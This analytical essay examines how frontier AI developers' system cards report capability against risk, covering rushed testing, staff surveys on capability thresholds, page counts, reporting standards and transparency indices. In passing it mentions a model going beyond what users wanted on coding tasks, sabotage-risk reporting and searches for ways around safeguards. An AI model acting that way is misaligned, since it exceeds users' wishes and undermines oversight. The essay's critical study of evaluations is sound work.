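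The staff accounts are good evidence that people felt rushed and reasonable evidence of why. They are much weaker evidence of what the cards left out, because a team can rush its tests and still report them candidly. One allegation can be compared with a published document. OpenAI had committed to training models further on specialised material, such as virology, to see how dangerous someone with bad intentions could make them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only in a limited way, with an older model. The Decoder noted that the o3-mini safety report gives a result for a specially trained GPT-4o on one biological task and none for newer models. OpenAI replied that there is no agreed procedure for such tests and that it discloses its methods in its reports.

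### Which version of the model the testers had

A model can keep changing until shortly before launch, so testers often work with an earlier version. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff told the Financial Times that releasing a different model from the one tested was bad practice. OpenAI said the tested versions were "basically identical" to the released ones. Outsiders can't check that claim from the card alone, because they would need results for both versions.

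Under one contract excerpt that OpenAI published, researchers may publish results from the public version of a model, but for two years they generally need written approval to publish results from versions that OpenAI never released. A researcher who noticed a difference between the early version and the product might therefore need OpenAI's permission to publish evidence of it.

Anthropic tested several versions of Opus 4.6, including some without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. For its automated tests of help with weapons, it reported the highest score any version reached. This choice makes the model look more dangerous, so it is hard to explain as marketing. Anthropic used an earlier version for the tests in which experts attempted biological planning tasks with the model's help, because those tests took longer. It then compared that version with the later one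 on the automated tests and concluded that their dangerous capabilities were similar. This check is sensible, but it assumes the automated tests can detect the differences that matter to an expert.

### Why developers run some tests and skip others

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues held ten semi-structured interviews in September 2025 for *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2026), asking staff at for-profit and non-profit AI developers about their motives. One interviewee from a company said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." The same person said that bias got reasonable attention but that "we downplay" it in the current political climate. Another interviewee said that companies don't report their environmental impact because they don't want to look bad.

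These are three different motives. Running a test only if it helps adoption fits the crowding-out charge well, and leaving out environmental costs to protect a company's image comes close to marketing. Playing down bias for political reasons might happen even at a developer with nothing to sell. Some interviewees also gave more ordinary explanations, such as a lack of good bias tests and a shortage of staff.

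Commercial pressure increased some kinds of testing. Interviewees said that toxic content gets intensive evaluation, and one explained that corporate customers worry about their reputations. We would expect this from the 100-hour example if some safety reporting has sales value.

Ten people are too few to show how common these motives are, and Reuel and colleagues acknowledge difficulty recruiting outside Europe and North America. The interviewees were anonymous, so readers cannot compare their statements with the documents their employers published. The interviewee who spoke about product adoption referred to "places like OpenAI and Anthropic", which suggests this person may work at neither.

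The interviews also covered social impact, including bias, privacy, emissions and the working conditions of content moderators. They did not cover catastrophic risks, where a developer's safety framework may commit it to a test whether or not customers care, so applying the remark about product adoption to biological weapons tests would be a guess. Reuel and colleagues separately scored release documents and found that reporting on bias and environmental impact declined over time, which is consistent with the interviews.

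### When formal tests give way to judgement

Even with enough time, a developer may be unable to tell from its tests whether a model has a given capability. Anthropic's safety framework sets a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic uses rule-out tests to show that a model falls below this threshold. A low score shows that the model lacks the capability, but a high score leaves open whether the model has it.

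Opus 4.6 reached the limits of most of these tests. On one set of research tasks it scored 0.6124, just above the rule-out limit of 0.6, which its predecessor had also exceeded. In a test of making code run faster, it achieved a 190-fold speedup with the standard tools, and an experimental set of tools more than doubled that to 427-fold. Anthropic equates a 300-fold speedup with about 40 hours of expert work. The model fell short on a few tasks, including the harder part of a test of building a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run.

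Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. It asked them whether the model could probably replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Anthropic went back to the five who had said yes, partly because several had given other answers that were inconsistent with this one. It reports that all five either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. The conclusions near the front of the card give the result as none of 16.

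The inconsistent answers were a fair reason to ask again. But Anthropic describes no similar check on the eleven respondents whose answer allowed the release to go ahead with existing safeguards, and rechecking just the yes answers can only lower their number. Anthropic had also set no limit in advance on how many yes answers would be too many. The full breakdown is on page 186, while "none of the 16" is on page 14. The passage on page 14 does mention that some respondents thought the model might already be close to the threshold with powerful enough tools.

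The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought the release was probably right but the formal procedure behind it had broken down, though he considered other developers' systems worse. He quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who saw clear potential for groupthink and social pressure in a survey of employees. He also quotes Peter Wildeford, who praised Anthropic for publishing so much detail but called for independent evaluators with real authority. In the card, Anthropic itself calls its case for ruling out the threshold more tenuous than for any earlier model, which supports their main criticism. Anthropic did have other evidence, including internal use in which the model failed tasks a junior researcher would have found straightforward.

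Anthropic acknowledges that its staff used Opus 4.6 to repair the software that was testing that model, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure". It did not think this created a significant risk, because it had found no sign of dangerous goals in the model, but it warned that hurried teams might accept code changes they do not fully understand.

Marketing did not make the tests too easy. A laboratory with no product would also have run out of useful tests, but it might have delayed the release until it had built harder ones. Anthropic released the model and promised a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. It published that report on 10 February. The critics found almost all their material, including the awkward survey answers, in Anthropic's own card, which counts against the idea that the company published only what would help sales.

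Anthropic's later cards rely on a different kind of judgement, a comparison with the company's other models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, dated 28 May, concludes that the model does not advance beyond the company's most capable one. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compared that model with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. Anthropic still ran new evaluations, but any mistake in the assessment of Fable 5 could carry over to Opus 5.

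## How much of the documentation is about capability and how much about risk

Staff accounts describe how developers produce system cards, but they cannot show whether the finished documents favour capability over risk. Counts of words, pages and completed sections are better evidence, although the result depends heavily on which documents one counts and how one classifies their contents.

### Half a million words

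Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) collected 22 model and system cards for frontier models, about 476,000 words in total, and tried to fit the most useful parts onto trading cards. They published the project as *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* in the newsletter Free Systems. They report that the system cards average about 30,700 words, which would take about two hours to read at 250 words a minute.

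A total of 476,000 words across 22 cards averages about 21,600 words per card, not the reported 30,700. The most likely explanation is that the reported average excludes the model cards, which are shorter than the system cards. If 14 of the 22 were system cards, for example, they would total about 430,000 words, leaving the other eight with an average of under 6,000 each. Some models also share a document. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in one system card, but the project's website, Free Systems' *Model Cards*, lists them separately.

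Campsie and colleagues also found that some cards focus on capability benchmarks, while others give much more space to safety evaluations, the model's behaviour or the decision to release it. The number of quantitative tests ranges from a handful to dozens. Anthropic's cards are the longest on average, whereas Grok had no extensive card until Grok 4.6, released in August 2026.

An average across such a mixed collection is a poor measure of how far the cards lean toward capability. If half the cards contained only benchmarks and the other half only safety tests, the collection would look balanced even though no card was.

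### One developer over two years

Comparing one developer's cards over time avoids some of this trouble. Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026), an exercise for software testers, counts six pages of assessment in Anthropic's June 2024 card for Claude 3.5, covering everything from reasoning to safety. The 2025 Claude 4 card had 124 pages in total. *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026), a short online summary, lists the February 2026 card at 212 pages, and Workroom Productions counts more than 200 pages of assessment in the April card for Claude Mythos Preview.

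The cards kept getting longer until June 2026, when Anthropic published its card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page, lists it at 319 pages. Anthropic revised the card twice that month, and the revised copy ends on page 317. Less than three months later, Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 was 212 pages long, a third shorter.

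Page counts are hard to compare across companies because companies divide their material differently. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi gives 14 pages for Google's card for that model and 217 for the safety and security report that Google published separately, so counting only the card would miss nearly all of Google's risk reporting. OpenAI publishes the GPT-5.6 card as a web page, so its length in pages depends on the layout. An online thread in July 2026 listed 319 pages for Claude Fable 5, 77 for GPT-5.6 and 26 for Gemini 3. An aggregator read the list as a decline, although the documents come from three companies and the list is not in chronological order, since Gemini 3 is the oldest of the three models.

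The thread therefore did not show a decline, but Anthropic's cards got shorter after it appeared. Their contents pages show which parts Anthropic cut.

### Sorting the pages of two system cards

The contents pages of Anthropic's June and September cards make it possible to estimate how much space each kind of material takes up. The coding rule is simple. Each chapter runs from its first page to the page before the next chapter, and all its pages go into one of four groups:

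- Capability benchmarks: the chapter on capabilities.
- Dangerous-capability evaluations: the chapter of evaluations under Anthropic's safety framework, and the cyber chapter up to the end of its capability tests.
- Model behaviour: the chapters on alignment and on model welfare, which concerns whether the model might have interests of its own that deserve protection.
- Safeguards: the rest of the cyber chapter, and the chapters on harmful requests and on the safety of models that act for a user.

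The count leaves out summaries, contents pages, introductions and appendices.

| Type of content | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability benchmarks | 56 pages (19%) | 40 pages (21%) |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 50 pages (17%) | 38 pages (20%) |
| Model behaviour | 153 pages (52%) | 76 pages (40%) |
| Safeguards | 33 pages (11%) | 38 pages (20%) |
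| Total | 292 pages | 192 pages |

The percentages do not add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

Capability benchmarks take up about a fifth of each card, and risk, behaviour and safeguards take up the rest. Measured by space, neither card is weighted toward capability.

Of the 100 pages cut between June and September, 77 were about model behaviour. The capabilities chapter shrank by 29%, and everything else by 36%. The alignment chapter alone went from 119 pages to 49. Its section on the model's internal workings, where researchers look for signs of information that the model's written output leaves out, fell from 20 pages to four. The UK AI Security Institute appears in four headings in Anthropic's June card and none in the September card, although Anthropic did report tests by other outsiders, including METR.

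The chapter got shorter as Anthropic became more worried. In June, Anthropic rated the alignment risk of its new model "very low". In September, it raised its rating to "low" because recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain.

The shorter chapter could have innocent explanations. Fable 5.1 was an update to a model that Anthropic had assessed at length only twelve weeks earlier, and Anthropic discussed the higher risk rating in a separate report in August. An editor may also have cut material that few people needed. But twelve weeks is not long, and a team with less time before a launch would also write a shorter chapter. The page counts are consistent with all of these explanations, so they cannot establish crowding out.

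#### How much the coding rule matters

The results depend more on the counting rule than on which card is counted. Dangerous-capability evaluations measure what the model can do, and if they are counted as capability, capability's share rises from 19% to 36% in the June card and from 21% to 41% in the September card. If model welfare is excluded instead, because it concerns possible harm to the model rather than to people, the shares become 22% and 24%.

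The chapter headings also separate similar tests. In the September card, Anthropic places protein design and organic chemistry in the capabilities chapter but RNA sequence design in the chapter on biological risk, although all of these tests measure skill in the life sciences. The headings mainly reflect Anthropic's reason for running each test.

Page counts are also a crude measure, because a chart can fill half a page with a few numbers while the most important admission in the card may take up a single dense paragraph. Sorting pages by topic ignores whether the results are good or bad, so a page praising a safeguard counts the same as one describing its failure.

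The order of the sections has changed too. Anthropic's cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and, in February 2026, Opus 4.6 covered capabilities before safety. By May, Anthropic had put the safety-framework evaluations first in its card for Opus 4.8, and it kept them ahead of the benchmarks in both cards counted here. It has since released newer models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Their card, which thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reviews chapter by chapter, again puts the safety-framework evaluations straight after the introductory material.

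#### Adding the announcement

Anthropic called Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 the "most advanced models for coding and knowledge work" in a launch post that Campsie and colleagues quote.

Including the announcement in the page count would change capability's share of the September package only slightly. If the announcement had five pages, all about capability, the share would rise from 21% to 23% (45 of 197 pages). Ten such pages would raise it to 25%, and it would take 112 to reach half.

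Capability's share is larger if one counts the pages people read instead of the pages the company published. Suppose 100 people read the five-page announcement and five of them also read all 192 pages in the table. Together they read 500 pages of announcement and 960 pages of card, 200 of which are about capability. Capability accounts for 700 of these 1,460 pages, or 48%. If only one of the 100 reads the card, the figure is 78%.

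The reader numbers are invented, and it is too harsh to assume that an announcement contains nothing about risk. Anthropic, for instance, used its launch post for Fable 5 to explain why the model blocks some requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Still, the example shows that a launch package can devote most of its pages to risk while most of its readers see mainly claims about capability. If capability claims are crowding out risk information here, they are doing so in readers' attention, and cutting the benchmarks from the card would do little to change that.

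#### A card that is almost all about safety

OpenAI divides its launch material differently. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes itself as a detailed report of OpenAI's work on the models' safety risks. It begins with the six most important things to know, all of which concern safety, followed by chapters on disallowed content and resistance to attacks. OpenAI's more recent cards have a similar emphasis. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has headings on attempts to bypass safeguards, hallucinations, and deceptive interactions with users. A November card, reviewed in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, starts with a safety overview and moves on to dangerous capabilities.

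A fair comparison between developers has to cover everything they publish at launch, because a company can increase the share of its system card devoted to risk just by publishing its benchmark tables elsewhere. On a simple page count of system cards, OpenAI would probably appear more devoted to risk reporting than Anthropic.

The six points in the GPT-5.6 card also show that the amount of safety material is a poor guide to its candour, because much of this material is relevant to safety but is also a case for buying the product. The first point is the unwelcome news that the model is more likely than its predecessor to go beyond what the user wanted on coding tasks, although OpenAI adds that this remains rare. Four others describe the strength of the safeguards or of the testing, including more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to search for ways around the safeguards.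 In the last, OpenAI argues that broad access will benefit security because defenders can find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them.

Some results could count as information about either capability or risk. The card gives scores on HealthBench Professional, which tests how well a model helps clinicians. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5, up from 51.8 for GPT-5.5. A hospital could read this as a selling point, and a patient as evidence that the model is less likely to give harmful advice. OpenAI adjusted the scores for length because long answers can earn extra points without being more useful, which lowered Sol's score from 64.1 to 60.5. The card reports both figures, which suggests that OpenAI wasn't interested only in publishing the most impressive number.

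### How detailed the reporting is on social harms

Two pages on bias may contain full results or only promises, so page counts don't show how much a developer has disclosed. Reuel and colleagues, whose interviews suggested that companies favour tests that help adoption, also scored how much detail developers published about seven topics in 186 reports released with their models. The topics were bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

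A report scored 0 on a topic if it contained no evaluation, 1 if it mentioned one vaguely, such as "We check for X", 2 if it gave a concrete result but little explanation of the method, and 3 if it gave enough detail for readers to understand the result and put it in context.

Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for third-party evaluations. The 0.77 probably includes some results that developers published after release. Weighting the study's quarterly average scores by the number of models gives an average of 0.56 for the 186 release reports. Both developer averages are below the score for a vague mention of a topic.

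The gap between developers' and outsiders' scores comes partly from the method. Reuel and colleagues found third-party studies by searching for each topic, so a study of bias entered the sample because it evaluated bias. A release report has to describe an entire model, and it got a zero for every topic it skipped. The outside studies do show that detailed reporting is possible on several of these topics, but a developer's report could be reasonable and still score much lower.

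The study also did not score how thoroughly the same reports covered capability benchmarks, so it shows that social-impact reporting is thin, but not that capability reporting was any better.

#### The decline in bias and environmental reporting

More worryingly, the average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. Developers knew how to report these costs in 2022, so a lack of suitable methods cannot explain the decline.

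The average for bias fell from 1.5 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 the next quarter. Each quarter contains a different mix of developers, and some contain only a few models (four in the 2022 quarter), so a single high or low average may not mean much. Comparing successive models from the same developer is more reliable. Meta reported on bias in detail for OPT, an early language model, and for the first two generations of Llama, but mentioned it only vaguely for the latest release in the study. Reuel and colleagues saw similar declines at Google and Anthropic.

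Long documents do not guarantee detail on these topics. Anthropic, which has the longest cards in the Free Systems collection, averaged 0.51 across the seven topics, compared with Google's 1.30, and scored zero on environmental costs. The scores cover models released up to the third quarter of 2025, before Anthropic's longest cards, but the September 2026 card does not look very different in this respect. It has seven pages on bias, political even-handedness and elections, but no heading in the contents mentions energy or emissions. One paragraph covers working conditions for the people Anthropic pays to rate and attack its models. In it, Anthropic commits to fair pay but does not give any wages.

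None of this shows a decline in reporting on catastrophic risks. Reuel and colleagues left out biosecurity and similar dangers, so they also excluded joint evaluations with organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's reporting on those dangers has grown. Its June 2026 card has 50 pages on dangerous capabilities, about eight times as many as the whole assessment of Claude 3.5. An overall verdict that "risk reporting" is rising or falling would hide cases where a developer reports much more about weapons but much less about its carbon emissions over the same period.

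### Cards for models that anyone can download

Frontier developers write a tiny fraction of all model cards. Liang and colleagues, who ran the download experiment on Hugging Face, also analysed 32,111 cards from the site as of October 2022. They used keywords to detect which standard sections each card contained.

| Section | All cards | 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
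| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

The gap between training and limitations is weak evidence that developers prefer promoting their work to admitting its faults, because the training section mostly contains settings, data and procedures. Performance results belong in the evaluation section, which developers completed even less often than the limitations section. Most of these cards neglected both capability claims and risk, so capability claims cannot have crowded out risk reporting.

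Among the 100 most-downloaded models, evaluation sections overtake limitations sections by eight percentage points, a modest tilt toward capability in the cards with the largest audience. Both sections are more common in these cards than in those of less popular models, but many of the limitations sections are cautious boilerplate. Liang and colleagues found disclaimers, such as a warning that the model is not intended for production, in 89.2% of the limitations sections for the top 100, compared with 11.6% across all cards.

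About 85% of the environmental sections appear to have come from tools that build a model and write part of its card automatically, so convenience seems to have mattered a great deal. Developers who might never have calculated their emissions published the figure when software supplied it.

More recent figures look better. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* covers the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026, all of them open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Of the 500, 498 had a model card and 376 (75.2%) had fields specific to safety.

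The figures of 17.4% and 75.2%, about three years apart, don't show how much safety documentation increased, because the first covers tens of thousands of cards, many by hobbyists, and the second covers only the most popular models. The nearest comparison from 2022 is the 39% of the top 100 with a limitations section, and even that uses a different definition. The 2026 study also searched for safety keywords, which can appear in a test result or in a warning with almost no information. The study found that safety sections often relied on phrases such as "may generate harmful content" without describing the tests, the failures or the conditions that caused them.

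Only 106 of the 500 cards mentioned an acceptable use policy. The others might state a licence, but standard open-source licences generally do not list the applications the developer considers dangerous.

The number of downloads had almost no relationship with how many governance-related keywords a card contained. This is evidence against the hope that market pressure will lead developers to disclose risks, at least among models that are already popular and free to download. If users strongly preferred models with good safety documentation, or if developers wrote more as their audience grew, downloads and keyword counts should rise together. The developer's identity predicted keyword counts much better. Cards from Meta and Google contained many more of the safety keywords than cards for Alibaba's Qwen models, some of which people download in very large numbers.

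## Whether outsiders can check the safety results reported

Even a very long risk section is of little use to outsiders who cannot follow the reasoning from its test results to the decision to release the model. For a dangerous-capability evaluation, they need to know:

- the task, and how it relates to a real danger
- which version of the model the developer tested, and whether its safeguards were on
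- how the developer handled elicitation
- a human baseline, which is the score that people with known expertise get on the same test
- the threshold in the developer's safety framework
- the result that would have led to a different decision

Readers can easily overlook whether a developer has said which scores it would consider concerning. A developer that has never said so can find a reason to call almost any score reassuring.

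### One virology score from the o3 card

OpenAI's card for o3, a reasoning model that some testers had for less than a week, reports a score of 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio created this test, which asks a model to work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. Such troubleshooting is closer to a real danger than a factual quiz is, because a novice trying to grow a virus would probably get stuck on practical problems.

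*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) explains why o3 could be better at this kind of work than the earlier o1 model, even though both scored 59%. OpenAI used a version of the test in which the model picks a single correct answer. In the version SecureBio recommends, which it published after the o3 card, the model has to identify every correct answer. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

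The recommended format is much harder to guess. A model choosing at random from five possible answers finds a single correct one 20% of the time, but the right combination only about 3% of the time. Reed and colleagues suggest that better models may no longer score higher on the easier format. This is plausible but unproven, because 59% leaves plenty of room for improvement and OpenAI also used an earlier, slightly different set of questions. The tie could also be partly chance. On a 300-question test, for example, a score of 59% has a margin of error of nearly six points either way, and the card has no labelled confidence interval for this result.

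The recommendation did not exist yet, so OpenAI could not have followed it, and OpenAI did say which format it used. But it did not explain how the format might affect the result, although it clearly explained why it changed another biology test, ProtocolQA, from multiple choice to open-ended questions.

The card also includes human baselines, which make the biology results look more worrying. In a June 2025 post on AI Lab Watch, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out that o3 matched or clearly beat the experts on three of the card's four biology tests. OpenAI's threshold is the ability to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of this threshold but had not reached it. It gave no rule connecting the scores to that conclusion and did not say which scores would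 have changed it. Readers can compare the virology result with the human baseline, but they have to trust OpenAI's judgement about whether the models reached the threshold.

### What three biological-risk reports left out

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) turned questions like these into a reporting standard for benchmarks on chemical and biological risk. They consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard's 28 criteria cover the test's relevance to a threat, its construction and grading, elicitation, the model's performance, baselines, and how the developer interpreted the results. At most 23 criteria normally apply to a single test because some are alternatives, such as those for tests graded by people and those for tests graded by software.

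STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer can get a high grade for a bad test by describing it fully. But the full description would also let readers see that the test was bad.

Reed and two colleagues, who had all helped write STREAM, applied it to the reports for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available in spring 2025. All three reports came out before STREAM, so a low grade does not mean that a developer broke a commitment.

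| | o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria at least partly met for one test | 11 of 20 (ProtocolQA) | 11 of 23 at most | 5 of 19 at most |
| Human baseline for the virology test | Yes | Yes | No |
| Labelled confidence intervals for the virology test | No | No | Yes |
| Example question from any test | No | No | No |
| Full account of elicitation | No | No | No |
| Specific results that would have changed the conclusion | No | No | No |

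Sixteen of the 23 criteria were at least partly met by some report, and eight were fully met. A developer could improve its report considerably just by copying what competitors already do. No report even partly met the other seven criteria, which include the last three rows of the table.

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, not with human experts, so readers could tell that it had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. This comparison slightly favors Gemini, because the experts took the harder version of the virology test. Beating experts on multiple-choice questions also does not show that a model could guide someone through the laboratory work.

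The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, also compared developers' disclosures, and its table lists the same Gemini card as including human and expert baselines for biological and chemical risk. Reed and colleagues are more convincing on this point, because they reproduce Google's chart, sent their findings to the company for comment, and agree with Stein-Perlman. Still, the disagreement shows how hard it can be to tell even whether a card contains a particular kind of information.

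Anthropic's Claude report describes a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons. Anthropic said the questions covered steps in turning a biological agent into a weapon but gave no example, so readers cannot tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a course of action. Planning would be a much more serious capability.

The comparison covers one kind of test in one area of risk, and Reed and colleagues accept that others could reasonably give different grades. Overall, they thought reporting had become more detailed over time.

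### Whether the scores support the conclusions

Stein-Perlman mainly complained that developers published strong results and called their models safe without explaining how both could be true. Google DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not "consistently or completely" help with the hardest stages of making a weapon, but gave scores only for six multiple-choice tests. Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4, the smaller of the two Claude 4 models, was below its thresholds of concern, but mostly did not explain what the thresholds for individual tests meant or which tests had led to that conclusion.

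The same problem affected cybersecurity. OpenAI said its models could not "sufficiently succeed" in professional-level hacking challenges, but its Deep Research system solved 70% of them, and OpenAI never said what would count as sufficient. Stein-Perlman thought DeepMind's cyber scores were low enough to suggest that its model was safe, though DeepMind had not disclosed its thresholds either.

Anthropic's reporting is particularly hard to defend in one of his examples. In its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic said that its version of LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests, had become too easy to be useful for ruling out dangerous capabilities. It used the test again in the Claude 4 report without mentioning this judgement. A reader who had not seen the previous report would have had no reason to discount the result.

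#### How elicitation changes a score

The AI Lab Watch post also argues that developers' tests substantially underestimate what models can do. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. On part of a benchmark for AI research tasks, METR scored a Claude model at 0.51, while Anthropic reported 0.21. DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of this kind, then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

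A model's reported success rate can depend heavily on the number of attempts it is allowed. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A developer could truthfully report either figure. The higher one is more relevant if a user can easily check each answer and try again, and the lower one if a single failure would expose an attacker or destroy scarce materials.

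Stein-Perlman describes these examples as cherry-picked, because developers publish too little for a systematic comparison. Anthropic also warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but did not explain why. The examples therefore show how large elicitation errors can be, but not their typical size.

#### Two reports from 2026

Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 answers part of this criticism. It describes the rule-out tests and staff survey discussed earlier in enough detail for readers to disagree with the decision. But Anthropic set no limit for the survey in advance, so the card still lacks the last item on the list.

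According to Samadi, Meta conceded in its report on Muse Spark that the model had probably reached a high-risk level in chemistry and biology before safeguards were applied, but argued that several layers of safeguards made the remaining risk acceptable. The report includes confidence intervals, scorecards and a log of changes. It is a big improvement on Meta's card for Llama 4, which, according to the Future of Life Institute, mentions expert-designed tests of weapons risks but gives no methods, scope or risk classification.

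A developer that concedes the dangerous capability no longer has to explain why a strong score is harmless. OpenAI did the same with GPT-5 in August 2025, when it treated the model as having reached its High threshold for biology and chemistry. The safety claim then depends on the safeguards, and Samadi argues that readers need to know how these were tested, whether they withstand deliberate attacks and how the developer will detect failures after release. Stein-Perlman's criticism still applies, but to the tests of the safeguards rather than the tests of capability.

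### How many claims have evidence behind them

Stein-Perlman chose his examples, so they cannot show how common unsupported claims are. Mahule, in *From Claims to Compliance*, tried to measure this by grading 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale based on OECD policy. Overall, 38.1% were well supported and 20.1% were unsubstantiated. Safety claims scored worst, with 26.3% well supported, 28.1% unsubstantiated and about 46% in between.

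The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that tests models independently of their developers. Neither source represents frontier developers' system cards well, because most Hugging Face cards are much shorter and HELM is not launching the models it tests. Safety claims were harder to verify than other claims in these documents, but the 26.3% figure should not be applied to OpenAI or Anthropic.

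Mahule gives an interval of 33.5% to 42.8% for the overall share of well-supported claims. The interval reflects sampling uncertainty, but a different grader might draw the line between "well supported" and "partly supported" elsewhere. A claim can also be well supported but false, or true without any published evidence.

### What transparency scores reward

Several projects score whole companies or models for openness. The best known, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gives a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, which looks like a sharp drop in openness.

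Much of the fall may have other causes. Fifty-five of the 100 indicators were new in 2025, only nine were unchanged, and Wan and colleagues deliberately made some of the rest stricter. The 2025 index also added four companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI), which averaged 21.5. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49. Among the nine companies scored in both years, scores fell by roughly six points on average.

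Seven of those nine scored lower. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and OpenAI from 49 to 35, while IBM rose from 64 to 95. Mistral fell from 55 to 18, but it had also stopped preparing its own report for the index, and companies that prepare one score about twice as high as those that leave the work to the researchers. Some information was actually lost, since AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

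Readers can also learn little about safety results from the total score, because only five indicators concern risks and another five concern a model's safeguards. The individual indicators are more useful. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability evaluations when they released their model, but only four published risk evaluations. These figures are better evidence of a tilt toward capabilities than the page counts of Anthropic's cards, because they cover more companies, including those that publish very little.

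Outsiders could rarely repeat the capability or risk evaluations. Two companies published the code and prompts for their capability evaluations, and one, IBM, did so for its risk evaluations. Only three published evidence that their safeguards worked, which is a problem if developers increasingly rely on safeguards to argue that their models are safe. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish capability results to help sales and withhold risk results for fear of lawsuits.

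Commercial motives may also encourage disclosure. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which take on some of a model's risks when they build products on it. This fits the earlier example in which customers reward safety reporting. However, these companies lead the others most on training data and computing resources, so their scores are weak evidence that business customers get better risk reporting.

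#### How xAI scored both 14 and 80

xAI received 14 points out of 100 in the Transparency Index and none for disclosures about risk. At about the same time, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, gave the company a score of about 80%, among the highest of any developer. Yet Free Systems, as mentioned above, dates the first extensive Grok documentation to Grok 4.6, a later model.

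The three assessments conflict less than they seem to. Wan and colleagues scored Grok 3, while Mamirov and colleagues reviewed the later Grok 4.1, whose card covers refusals, resistance to attacks and dangerous knowledge. The Transparency Index has 34 indicators on training data, computing and other resources, and xAI disclosed almost nothing about these. Critical risks and safety evaluations make up 45% of the Atlas score. The Atlas also counts information from blog posts and other public pages, so a company can score well without an extensive card.

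Grok 4's short system card covers biology and cyber tests on pages 5 and 6, according to the Future of Life Institute comparison. The card names the benchmarks and gives scores but does not classify the model under a safety framework, so readers cannot tell from it what results xAI would have considered too dangerous.

The Atlas would not penalise that omission much. Its software searches for public information on each topic, and three language models vote on whether the information is detailed, merely mentioned or absent. The scoring table has no entry for human baselines, thresholds or results that would have changed a decision. Red-teaming results are worth 1% of the total, the same as naming the organisation that developed the model. A detailed account of a child-safety test is worth up to 4%, whether the model passed or failed.

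Scoring 50 models with this method cost less than $3, so anyone could repeat it after every launch. Mamirov and colleagues also used only information that an ordinary member of the public could find. They acknowledge that developers might write their documentation to raise their scores, but think that requiring detail and comparing companies over time would limit this. But the three language models used for scoring may all overrate confident, specific prose, and a majority vote would not correct an error they share.

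Completeness scores are good at finding documents that do not discuss a risk, but much worse at distinguishing a thorough argument from a thorough description, which is the difference that matters most for the longest cards. STREAM is also a completeness score, but more of its criteria concern the steps from a result to a conclusion.

### When a better safety score means a more capable model

Even a fully documented safety test can mislead readers if it mostly measures general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses its title word to mean presenting capability gains as progress on safety, a narrower meaning than the one given earlier.

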